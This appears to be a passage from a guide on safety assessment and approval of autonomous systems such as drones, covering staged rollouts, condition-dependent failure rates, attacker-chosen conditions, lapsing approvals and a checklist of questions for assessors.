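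Developers should also release updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1 per cent of the computers that later crashed, and waited for the result, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

A system's failure rate can rise because its operating conditions change, even if the software stays the same and nobody breaks a rule. Suppose the drone fails once in 100,000 flights in dry weather and once in 5,000 in rain. If 5 per cent of its flights are in rain, the overall rate is about one in 51,000. If the team accepts more work in autumn and the share rises to 30 per cent, the rate more than triples, to about one in 15,000. The operator therefore has to record the conditions of each flight as well as any failures.

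Average failure rates are a poor measure of the risk from attackers, because attackers choose the conditions. A pattern that confuses a drone's camera might appear by chance on one flight in 10 million, but an attacker who discovers it can display it on every flight. Testers should estimate how much effort an attack would take and how quickly the defenders would notice it, and search for weaknesses again whenever a new kind of attack appears.

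Approval should lapse on a fixed date. It should lapse sooner if the software, hardware, operating conditions or permitted actions change beyond what the safety case covers, or if the operator stops collecting the data needed to notice such changes. The system can then return to the last release stage that the evidence still supports, which may be less disruptive than withdrawing it. Kalra and Paddock recommended that regulators plan from the start to revise the rules as they learn, using pilot projects and scheduled reviews.

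### Questions for the assessor

An assessor should be able to answer these questions from the file:

1. What exactly may the system do, where, and under whose authority?
2. What is the worst credible harm, and how rarely must it happen?
3. How many independent trials support that rate, and how closely did they resemble real use?
4. Which failures did testers find by searching for them, and how often would those occur?
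5. What did any formal proof assume, and does it cover the version now awaiting release?
6. What share of planted errors did the human supervisors catch, and in how much time?
7. Which challenges to the safety case remain unanswered, and who accepted the risk?
8. What event would reduce the system's authority, and who would notice it?
9. When does the approval lapse?
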